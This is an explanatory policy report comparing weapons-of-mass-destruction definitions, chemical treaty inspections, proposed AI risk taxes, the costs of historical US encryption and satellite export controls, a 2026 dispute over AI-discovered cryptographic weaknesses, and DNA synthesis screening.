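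One gap is "metabolic sabotage", which means using microbes to damage materials. Bacteria already corrode steel pipes and crumble sewer concrete, and engineered strains might do it in weeks instead of months. Because these organisms don't infect people, they fall outside the usual biosecurity lists. The other gap is the "cyber-biothreat". An attacker might hack a DNA synthesis company so that its machines make a toxin, or might shut down vaccine production. The paper's example is the NotPetya malware, which halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck in 2017 and caused over $1.3 billion in damage.

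Borkar and colleagues propose that the treaty's members affirm that biological agents include those that harm "inanimate entities" essential to society, and that biological weapons include computer code designed to produce such agents or disrupt critical biological supplies. Under a "functional harm" principle, any technology with enough disruptive potential would receive biosecurity scrutiny, whatever the mechanism.

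The existing treaty may need less repair than this suggests. It bans biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" when they have no peaceful justification, so it already covers a toxin made with a hacked synthesiser. Its central article does not mention disease. Corrosive microbes are a better case for clarification, because a government could plausibly claim that they were sabotage tools outside the treaty. NotPetya fits the new wording badly because it was not designed to disrupt vaccines. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread to Merck by accident. The Convention also has no inspectorate, and new definitions alone would not help it judge a laboratory's intentions. Borkar and colleagues themselves raise this problem, asking how it could judge a laboratory that was secretly weaponising a plastic-eating fungus.

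### Should cyber weapons, drone swarms or AI count?

Mauroni and colleagues think some newer weapons may deserve to be called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). A cyber weapon could escape control and damage industrial systems around the world. A swarm of armed autonomous drones could kill on a large scale while relying on AI that is easy to fool. The four co-authors disagree about the right answer and call for a debate on whether to expand, supplement or drop the term. A study of warfare in 2040, *Future Implications of Emerging Disruptive Technologies on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, goes further and predicts that attackers will combine several technologies to produce WMD-like effects. A licensing officer could not use that forecast to decide which component to stop.

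Their article also makes much of the case against loose definitions. When Syria dropped chlorine bombs, the American ambassador to the UN described them as no less evil than chemical weapons, although using chlorine that way is plainly chemical warfare under the treaty. Washington campaigned to disarm Syria of sarin but made no comparable effort over chlorine. If officials later threaten to punish the use of "weapons of mass destruction", a hostile government has to guess whether the sarin or the chlorine precedent applies. In the United States, describing plots that involve crude ricin mash as WMD plots may mislead Congress, since they could not plausibly cause mass casualties.

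Widening the term also has less legal effect than it appears to. Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to act against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by name, so calling a drone swarm a WMD would not bring it under the resolution. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, however, bans placing "weapons of mass destruction" in orbit without defining them. If cyber weapons counted, governments could argue over whether the software on a rival's satellite violated the treaty.

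AI raises a further difficulty because it is a general-purpose technology. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have countless uses outside war. A particular AI-guided weapon can be banned, at least in principle, but banning the underlying technology would be like banning engines because tanks have them. Specialists have tended to treat AI as worsening existing dangers. In April 2026 more than 100 experts from governments, universities, national laboratories and the AI industry met in California to discuss "anticipatory arms control". The agenda, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), was the intersection of powerful AI with nuclear war, WMD proliferation and pandemics.

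Chemistry is also a general-purpose technology, but governments have regulated its weapons uses for almost 30 years without classifying the chemical industry as an arms industry.

### The chemical treaty's bargain with industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. This rule is called the general purpose criterion, and because it covers quantity, it does not depend on intent alone. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a few grams of a nerve agent, but not several tonnes, even if its director claims a permitted purpose.

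The treaty also forbids members to help anyone "in any way" with prohibited activity, and requires them to enforce its bans on their own citizens and companies through criminal law. A firm that knowingly supplied an AI model to a nerve-agent programme would break that rule, even though no chemical list mentions software.

Inspectors cannot use a purpose test to decide where to go, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also report, since many could switch to making chemicals for weapons.

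| Category | Example | Civilian use | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that opens a site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | 100 grams at a research laboratory | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
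| Unlisted organic chemicals | Acetone | Solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Some Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds, as do unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

An ink factory that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, for example, reports the amount to its government, which passes the declaration to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Because the factory uses more than 10 tonnes a year, inspectors may visit with as little as 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. They compare stocks, records and equipment with the declaration and look for signs that someone has diverted the chemical or made any Schedule 1 chemical. A plant that makes phosgene or acetone gets five days' notice and a visit of about a day.

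Companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The treaty therefore binds OPCW staff to secrecy and provides for "managed access", under which a host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. An inspector can then confirm that a reactor contains no nerve agent without finding out how the company makes its product. For further protection, the US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample could leave the country for analysis.

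In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. Roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so at that rate the average site would be inspected about once every 20 years, though inspectors visit riskier sites more often. The OPCW pays for the inspections, and companies mainly spend staff time on paperwork and hosting visits.

The chemical industry's behaviour is better evidence of the treaty's cost to business than any estimate of paperwork hours. American chemical companies helped shape the treaty and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it. From 2000 the treaty barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and the industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost American firms as much as $600 million a year in sales. That was a lobby's forecast, like ITIF's later estimate of the damage from technology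 controls, but it predicted losses from staying outside the treaty, not from joining it.

### Where the purpose test runs out

A definition based on purpose can cover too much. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on one thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the treaty. The law's literal wording covered her act because she had used a toxic chemical to hurt someone. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected that reading, holding that Congress had not meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case.

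The treaty's permitted purposes are also open to dispute. In 2002, Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosol that contained fentanyl derivatives, and more than 120 hostages died. It was disputable whether this counted as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. The treaty's members decided only in 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception.

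Compliance is the harder problem. The general purpose criterion bans chlorine as a weapon, for example, but chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules, and factories don't have to declare that they make it because it isn't an organic chemical. OPCW investigators later established that Syria went on using chlorine as a weapon after joining the treaty in 2013. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

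Still, the criterion has repeatedly covered chemicals that the schedules missed. When Russian agents tried to kill Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, they used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the schedules did not yet list, but the criterion still made the attack illegal. Members added the family to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the amendment took effect the next year.

In an extreme example of that problem, published in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took MegaSyn, a generative AI model built to propose new medicines, and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. It identified about 40,000 in under six hours, including nerve agents, according to Vestergaard's *A Critical Juncture* (2025). No committee could assess that many and add them to a schedule before someone generated another batch. But they don't need to be listed, because under the general purpose criterion any of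 them becomes a chemical weapon once someone makes it in order to poison people.

The output was a set of predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. Anyone who wanted to use one as a poison would still have to work out how to produce it, obtain the ingredients and handle it. The researchers ran the calculation to warn of the danger, a purpose the treaty permits, but a weapons programme could run it too and get the same file. Inspectors would see no difference, because a few hours of computing involve no bulk chemicals and no production plant. The OPCW has set up a temporary working group on AI, according to GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other Emerging Technologies*.

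The treaty is therefore a good model for defining offences involving AI, but a poor one for detecting them at the design stage. AI controls may also lack an advantage the treaty had, because most major militaries saw little value in chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas many of them now want AI.

### Pricing the danger instead of denying the item

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), an article in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, proposes moving further away from lists. Pan and Cheng wrote it shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that people could download, modify and run on their own hardware. They argue that this made it impossible to verify how such a model is used or to enforce its safeguards, which ruled out an approach based on nuclear inspections. They also doubt that existing institutions could cope, because disarmament forums need consensus,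 few diplomats know the technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has no mandate to monitor AI models.

Pan and Cheng draw on climate policy. A factory that pollutes a river harms people who neither make nor buy its products, which economists call a negative externality. Pan and Cheng argue that AI developers create one too when their models make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to acquire, and that governments should therefore make the developers bear the cost.

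Their main policy tool is a global tax on AI developers and consumers, set according to how much each product is assessed to contribute to CBRN risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $1 billion a year from a model and pays 2% if evaluators rate it dangerous or 0.5% if they rate it safe. Safeguards that changed the rating to safe would cut its tax from $20 million to $5 million a year, so installing them would save money if they cost less than $15 million a year. The government does not have to specify the safeguards, which helps because developers know their models far better than regulators do. The revenue would pay for the extra monitoring the models require.

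Developers could also earn offsets by contributing to nonproliferation, for example by funding research or building tools that review surveillance footage from nuclear plants, spot suspicious procurement, or help customs officers recognise controlled goods. Finally, governments would form a club. Responsible developers would receive tax credits and free trade in semiconductor hardware, while careless companies would face moderate export controls and careless countries would face tariffs. The scheme therefore keeps denial as a penalty for bad conduct. Pan and Cheng take the idea from the economist William Nordhaus's work on climate clubs, but the chemical treaty's ban on trade with non-members is a closer precedent, and it helped win the chemical industry's support.

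They rely on Resolution 1540 for legal authority. They want governments to affirm that its duties extend to AI, and they want the General Assembly to appoint experts to define the externalities and study how to price them.

The obvious problem is that the risk a model adds, unlike carbon dioxide, has no agreed unit of measurement, and Pan and Cheng concede that it may be hard to quantify. Offsets add to the problem. Planting trees in one country can, at least in theory, cancel emissions in another because both affect the same atmosphere, but better cameras at a nuclear plant do not offset the help a model gives someone trying to make a pathogen.

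The tax is also least effective against the models that prompted it, which developers give away. A developer may earn little directly from such a model, so a tax on revenue would raise little, and a flat fee would need a government willing to collect it. Even if the developer installs safeguards to earn a lower rate, anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. The incentive works best on companies that sell access through their own servers, because they can watch for misuse and cut off customers.

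Pan and Cheng are confident that a moderate tax would not hold back innovation, because DeepSeek's methods had cut the cost of language models by as much as 96%. Falling costs make a tax easier to afford, but how developers responded would depend on the rate and on whether competitors in other countries paid it too.

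## Encryption and satellites: what two earlier US controls cost

Most estimates of the cost of export controls, including ITIF's, are forecasts made before the rules took effect. Two older US controls lasted long enough for people to look for actual damage, and they remain the best-documented tests of the claim that strict controls hurt the country that imposes them. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition until the end of 1996 and restricted its export until 2000. It classed commercial satellites as munitions from 1999 to 2014. Only the satellite controls had much to do with WMD, because a rocket that launches satellites closely resembles a long-range missile.

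The munitions classification caused much of the harm. In the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of outside experts compared the State Department's rules for munitions with the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. Commerce officials had 120 days to decide on a licence, and by law they had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. State Department officials had no deadline and could ignore foreign availability. They could refuse a licence simply because they thought the export was against the national interest, and no court could review their decision.

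### The 40-bit limit

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values.

Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence. Officials then loosened the rules in stages, and in 1992 they agreed with the software industry that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's list. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and suspected a political compromise.

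The limit was soon outdated. In January 1996 an MIT student used a single $83,000 graphics computer to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken 2,700 years, because there are 65,536 times as many. Three years later, campaigners using a purpose-built machine and a network of nearly 100,000 PCs broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this effort in its history of the dispute.

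The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign communications. It also wanted a way to monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to foreign communications, so the controls could succeed by delaying that loss.

By that standard the controls had some success. The committee judged that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American companies made more than half of all information technology sales and few foreign companies offered ordinary office software with encryption built in. Most of the encryption software available online was separate security software, which is less convenient than encryption inside a word processor. Critics who called the controls pointless often cited a survey by the security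 company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and found serious flaws, including products that accepted a key one character long, though it added that American products were not necessarily better.

The controls did little against the most important targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, and the committee said some foreign targets already used codes that were unbreakable in practice. It also warned against giving the controls too much credit for the low use of encryption abroad, because Americans rarely used it either.

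### Who paid for the weak keys

The committee concluded that the export controls had also weakened the encryption in many products sold in the United States. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a boxed version with 128-bit keys but limited the downloadable version to 40 bits, since foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the weaker version because downloading was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected many not to bother.

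The export rules' effect on the domestic market was partly intentional. American law put no limit on encryption inside the country, but the Congressional Research Service says that the Clinton administration used the export rules to influence that market indirectly, knowing that most companies would not pay to make separate domestic and export versions of a product.

The rules also deterred companies from building products that might have been legal. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if a user could add it. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be routine. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely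 to leave encryption out.

Industry measured the damage in lost sales. Jim Bidzos, president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, said in Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997), "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography." Trade associations, which the affected companies fund, supplied most of the estimates that the National Research Council collected. The largest later estimate came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank.

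| Who made the estimate | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing another group's survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Company revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue at risk in 2000 on encryption products | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Revenue at risk in 2000 on the computer systems sold with them | $30–60 billion |
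| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Losses across the US economy by 2002 | $35–96 billion |

These numbers measure different things. If a customer rejects a spreadsheet because its encryption is weak, the company loses the whole sale, even though nobody buys a spreadsheet for its encryption. An estimate can therefore count only the security product or the entire computer system around it. The committee's uncertainty about the size of the affected market spanned a factor of more than 100. It also found "lost sale" hard to define, because a foreign customer who never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding export licences or may think American products cost too much.

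The Economic Strategy Institute's study was presented as more independent than the others. Its main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry, according to Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. Neither Gillogly nor McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, named the study's funder. The study included indirect losses, such as the savings companies gave up by avoiding cheaper networks they thought were too insecure.

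The institute said that key escrow, a plan for third parties to hold spare keys that the police could obtain, would raise its highest estimate from $96 billion to $140 billion over five years, or by $8.8 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had put the cost of requiring key escrow at $200 million to $2 billion a year. The two bodies did not count exactly the same costs, but the gap suggests that the institute's top figure was on the high side.

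None of the big forecasts could be verified as having come true. The institute assumed that the policy would continue until 2002, but the government abandoned it in January 2000. Substitution was under way by then. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some specialist companies had suffered badly, including one that told its trade association it had lost a third of its revenue. But American companies still dominated operating systems, browsers and office software when the rules changed, so the feared loss of the wider software market had not happened.

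### Bernstein and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read, and discuss it online. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The judge then ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The administration had meanwhile moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and the judge struck down the new rules as well. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the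 rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate safeguards such as firm deadlines and court review.

Bernstein's victory set no lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before that happened. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export controls were lawful. Both cases concerned code that people write and read, so it is debatable whether their reasoning extends to model weights.

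The controls had also become hard to take seriously. The State Department allowed the export of a printed textbook containing encryption code but refused an export licence for a disk with the same code. In 1997 supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, shipped its source code to Europe as printed books, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

The government loosened the controls in steps. In December 1996 it raised the key-length limit for easily exportable products to 56 bits and removed it for products with key recovery, a new name for key escrow. In September 1999 it announced that, with some exceptions, companies could export products with keys of any length, even without key recovery. It issued the rules the following January. Pressure had come from Bernstein's lawsuit, from a bill to loosen the controls that five House committees had worked on, and from the growing number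 of foreign products. Companies still had to submit many products for a one-time review, so the government stopped blocking most exports but kept much of its ability to see what companies were selling.

Some of the damage from the encryption controls continued after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using one, a risk that no estimate of lost sales had included.

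### Why satellites became munitions

Controls on satellites moved in the opposite direction. In 1996 the Clinton administration finished moving commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. That February a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, veered off course and crashed near the launch site, killing people on the ground. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover another launch. The satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, organised one with engineers from several companies, including Hughes, which had lost a satellite in a Long March failure a year earlier.

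The reviewers told the Chinese engineers that they were probably blaming the wrong part of the rocket's guidance unit, and Loral's staff sent China a copy of the report without a licence. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and Hughes had passed on knowledge that could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Before the committee published its findings, Congress passed a law in October 1998 that returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999. Loral and the owners of Hughes's satellite business later settled for $20 million and $32 million respectively.

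Congress was alarmed specifically by American engineers helping to diagnose Chinese rocket failures. But it put satellites and their parts under the arms rules, known as ITAR (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations), regardless of the buyer, so sales to Canadian or British customers were also covered.

### Counting the lost satellites

The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The assessment estimated that ITAR had cost American companies an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.

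The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked again in a larger survey that companies were legally required to answer. Of 3,780 respondents, 995 used the export control system for space products, and about a third of these said they had lost sales. According to the BIS report, *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), their losses totaled between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. Most had lost less than $2 million, but two reported losing more than $100 million each.

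The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year, along with about 9,000 direct jobs a year, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The annual revenue loss was more than three times the government's estimate for the middle of the period. More than 70% of respondents to the association's survey reported lost sales, according to SpaceNews. The association surveyed makers of satellites and components, whereas the government's larger survey also included universities and other organisations with less to lose.

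The fall in market share, which looks like the most striking evidence, had several causes. The telecommunications boom collapsed after 2000, and satellite operators ordered less. Invented sales figures can show how to separate that slump from the loss of share. Suppose that world sales fell from $10 billion to $6 billion while the American share fell from 63% to 41%. American revenue would drop by $3.84 billion, from $6.3 billion to $2.46 billion. With an unchanged share, the slump alone would have cut revenue by $2.52 billion. The lower share accounts for the remaining $1.32 billion, which is the most that anyone could blame on ITAR.

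Even the lower share had other causes. American manufacturers did unusually well from 1996 to 1998, when they were building large fleets of satellites for the phone networks Iridium and Globalstar. Both networks later went bankrupt, and comparable orders did not follow for years. Meanwhile, European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies. The euro also lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between its launch in January 1999 and late 2000. This made European satellites cheaper when customers were placing orders that would become revenue a few years later.

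The behavior of customers and suppliers is better evidence. Foreign companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites and parts, and American respondents to the 2014 survey mentioned such products 71 times. One said that foreign contractors had specifically asked it to leave ITAR equipment out of its bids. Another called American companies "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. 128 respondents thought that the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. Customers might buy a European satellite because the euro was cheap, but a manufacturer would not redesign one to avoid American parts for that reason.

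The respondents stood to gain from looser rules, and BIS prompted them with a list of eight possible harms. Some of their losses also came from confusion about the rules. One large company turned down a Canadian firm's order for magnets because it could not work out whether the rules applied, even though the Canadian firm said the parts were not controlled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's presentation *U.S. Space Industry Deep Dive Assessment* (2014) shows that respondents' space-related sales outside the United States rose from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012 and totalled $21.9 billion over the four years. The reported losses therefore equalled roughly 5% to 9% of foreign sales. When respondents ranked threats to their long-term survival, foreign competition made the top ten and export controls did not, though larger companies mentioned the controls more often. These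 figures cannot show how much business American companies would have had if foreign rivals had never learned to do without them.

Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country. Engineers who don't build satellites for export can usually build something else. If a satellite would have sold for $100 million, and the same people and materials instead produce other goods worth $90 million, the economy loses $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* makes this argument about export controls in general, and notes that the effect on long-run growth is a separate and much more uncertain cost.

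That long-run harm may have been greatest in research. Among universities that used the export control system, 28% had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9% of companies. Universities rarely export satellites, but they employ foreign students and professors, so deemed-export rules can apply to their research. One university could no longer launch its educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners did not want to deal with ITAR.

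### What China went without

The control did stop China from buying American satellites, and China lost the business of launching satellites that contained American parts. Loral built the Chinasat 8 satellite for a Chinese customer but never received permission to ship it. Under the new law, Defense Department monitors also oversaw launches abroad, which made another unlicensed failure review less likely.

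The control could not undo what the engineers had already told China in 1996. No Long March launch failed between October 1996 and August 2009. China put an astronaut into orbit in 2003 and destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. The control did not stop China from developing rockets or military space technology, though nobody knows how much faster China might have moved with American help.

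China also found another supplier, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space. The company sold China communications satellites that it described as free of ITAR parts, and Chinese rockets launched them. In 2013 the company ended that product line after learning that some American components in the satellites were subject to ITAR. China had been getting satellites with American parts while American satellite makers lost the orders.

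Congress let the president loosen the satellite rules in January 2013. In May 2014 BIS published regulations that moved most commercial, scientific and civil satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's list (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014). Sixteen critical technologies stayed on the munitions list, and the ban on exports to China remained. The biggest foreign customers of American space companies were in Canada, Japan, France, Britain and Germany, so the United States could remove much of the burden on trade without opening exports to China. A narrower rule in 1999 might have avoided much of the damage. The reform's effect on market share is hard to isolate because SpaceX soon began building thousands of its own satellites.

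### The 2026 dispute over code-breaking

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. By 2026 it was worried that AI would break encryption already in wide use. Much of the internet still relied on older methods such as RSA, and organisations were moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

At first, the AI companies published the cryptographic weaknesses they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have become good at finding such weaknesses at a better time, because the world was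 still choosing new cryptographic methods and could test them first.

The companies handled later findings differently. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The request was several weeks old by then, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

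Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause.

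What the NSA asked for is still in dispute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

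Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust an encryption method only after experts have spent years trying to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited the article in their statement, have an obvious interest in continuing their research.

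The argument is still strong, and the companies' own account supports it. If two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. Similarly, in the early 1970s British government mathematicians secretly discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of secure online payments, and American academics reinvented it within a few years. A pause would also interfere with safety testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI examine their models' code-breaking abilities before release partly to learn what the models can do.

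The case for a pause depends on the risk that spies will steal even unpublished findings. Each new finding gives them more to steal before the world has replaced its old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, but banks, governments and hospitals may take much longer. A short pause could therefore help if rival laboratories were far behind, but if they were close, it would mostly delay the people trying to find the weaknesses first and warn everyone else.

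Under the old controls, Bernstein could challenge a written rule in court, but when a company quietly agrees to a request, a judge has nothing to review. VandeHei compares the NSA's broader scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies have kept their methods secret for good reason, but that secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from judging how serious the weaknesses are or whether the benefits of a pause would outweigh the harms.

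## DNA synthesis: screening orders instead of restricting exports

The encryption and satellite rules hurt American companies mostly by blocking sales. For engineered pathogens, governments increasingly rely on DNA manufacturers to screen each order and customer, and nearly all orders still ship. Export controls on biological items remain in place, but they have never worked as well as the nuclear ones.

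### Why biology resists the nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium and plutonium by weight. A bomb needs a certain amount of one or the other, and few plants can make either, so a shortfall in the accounts is a warning. This accounting fails for microbes because they reproduce. A single bacterium that divides every half hour can have more than a million descendants after ten hours, so a thief needs only a trace, too little for an audit to miss. Many dangerous microbes also live in soil, animals or patients, where nobody keeps an inventory.

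The equipment is no easier to single out, because fermenters that could grow a biological weapon also produce vaccines, insulin and food enzymes. Vaccine research also overlaps with weapons research, since vaccine developers often have to grow the pathogen, make parts of it, and study how it infects cells.

Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) found in *Bio Plus X* that AI, robotics and 3D printing add to the difficulty, but warned against exaggerating this, because using these tools to make a weapon still took expertise that most people lacked. According to Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) in *Competitive Compliance*, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people could already assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. That is one scientist's estimate, but even a much smaller number would be too many to watch individually.

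### What the Australia Group lists cover

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it also commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of materials and knowledge for peaceful work. Brockmann and Héau (2025) explain in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* that many states use export licences to meet both obligations. The Australia Group, whose lists guide these licences, includes 42 states and the EU, but not China or Russia.

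The lists name viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that harm people, animals or crops. They also cover genetic material, such as DNA that codes for a listed toxin, even if a machine made it from chemicals. Like the entry for reaction vessels, the equipment entries define what they cover by technical specifications. Examples include fermenters of 20 litres or more that can keep what they grow from escaping, and automated DNA synthesisers designed to make continuous strands of more than 1,500 bases (the "letters" of DNA) with an error rate below 5%.

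Export controls apply only when something leaves the country. A company in California needs a licence to send the gene for a listed toxin to a laboratory abroad, but not to send it to a customer in Ohio. An export officer would never see the Ohio order, though other American rules restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

A DNA sequence can also be emailed as text. Researchers have posted the genomes of most well-known pathogens in public databases, so export controls exempt them as published information. Sending an unpublished sequence abroad may require a licence, but it is as hard to detect as sending a 3D-printing file, and the recipient can have the DNA made locally.

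Cloud laboratories create a similar gap. These automated facilities run experiments for customers who send instructions online. A foreign customer can use a listed machine that never crosses a border, and may receive only data. The catch-all control may then be the only one that applies.

Licensing offices struggle even with the transfers they see. Brockmann and Héau report that in most states, licensing staff and budgets have not kept up with growing trade and longer control lists, which slows decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* describes DNA synthesis controls and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against someone making a harmful agent from scratch, and the capacity to enforce them as inadequate.

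### Checking the order and the customer

Synthesis is the step that turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order is useful to the authorities because it shows what someone wants and who wants it.

Suppose a university laboratory orders a viral gene for vaccine research. The supplier confirms that the laboratory exists and that the buyer works there. Its software compares the sequence with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags a match. A biologist at the supplier examines the match and asks the laboratory what the gene is for and whether its safety committee has approved the work. If the answers make sense, the supplier ships the gene. The supplier would refuse the same order from someone with no laboratory and no explanation, and might call the FBI.

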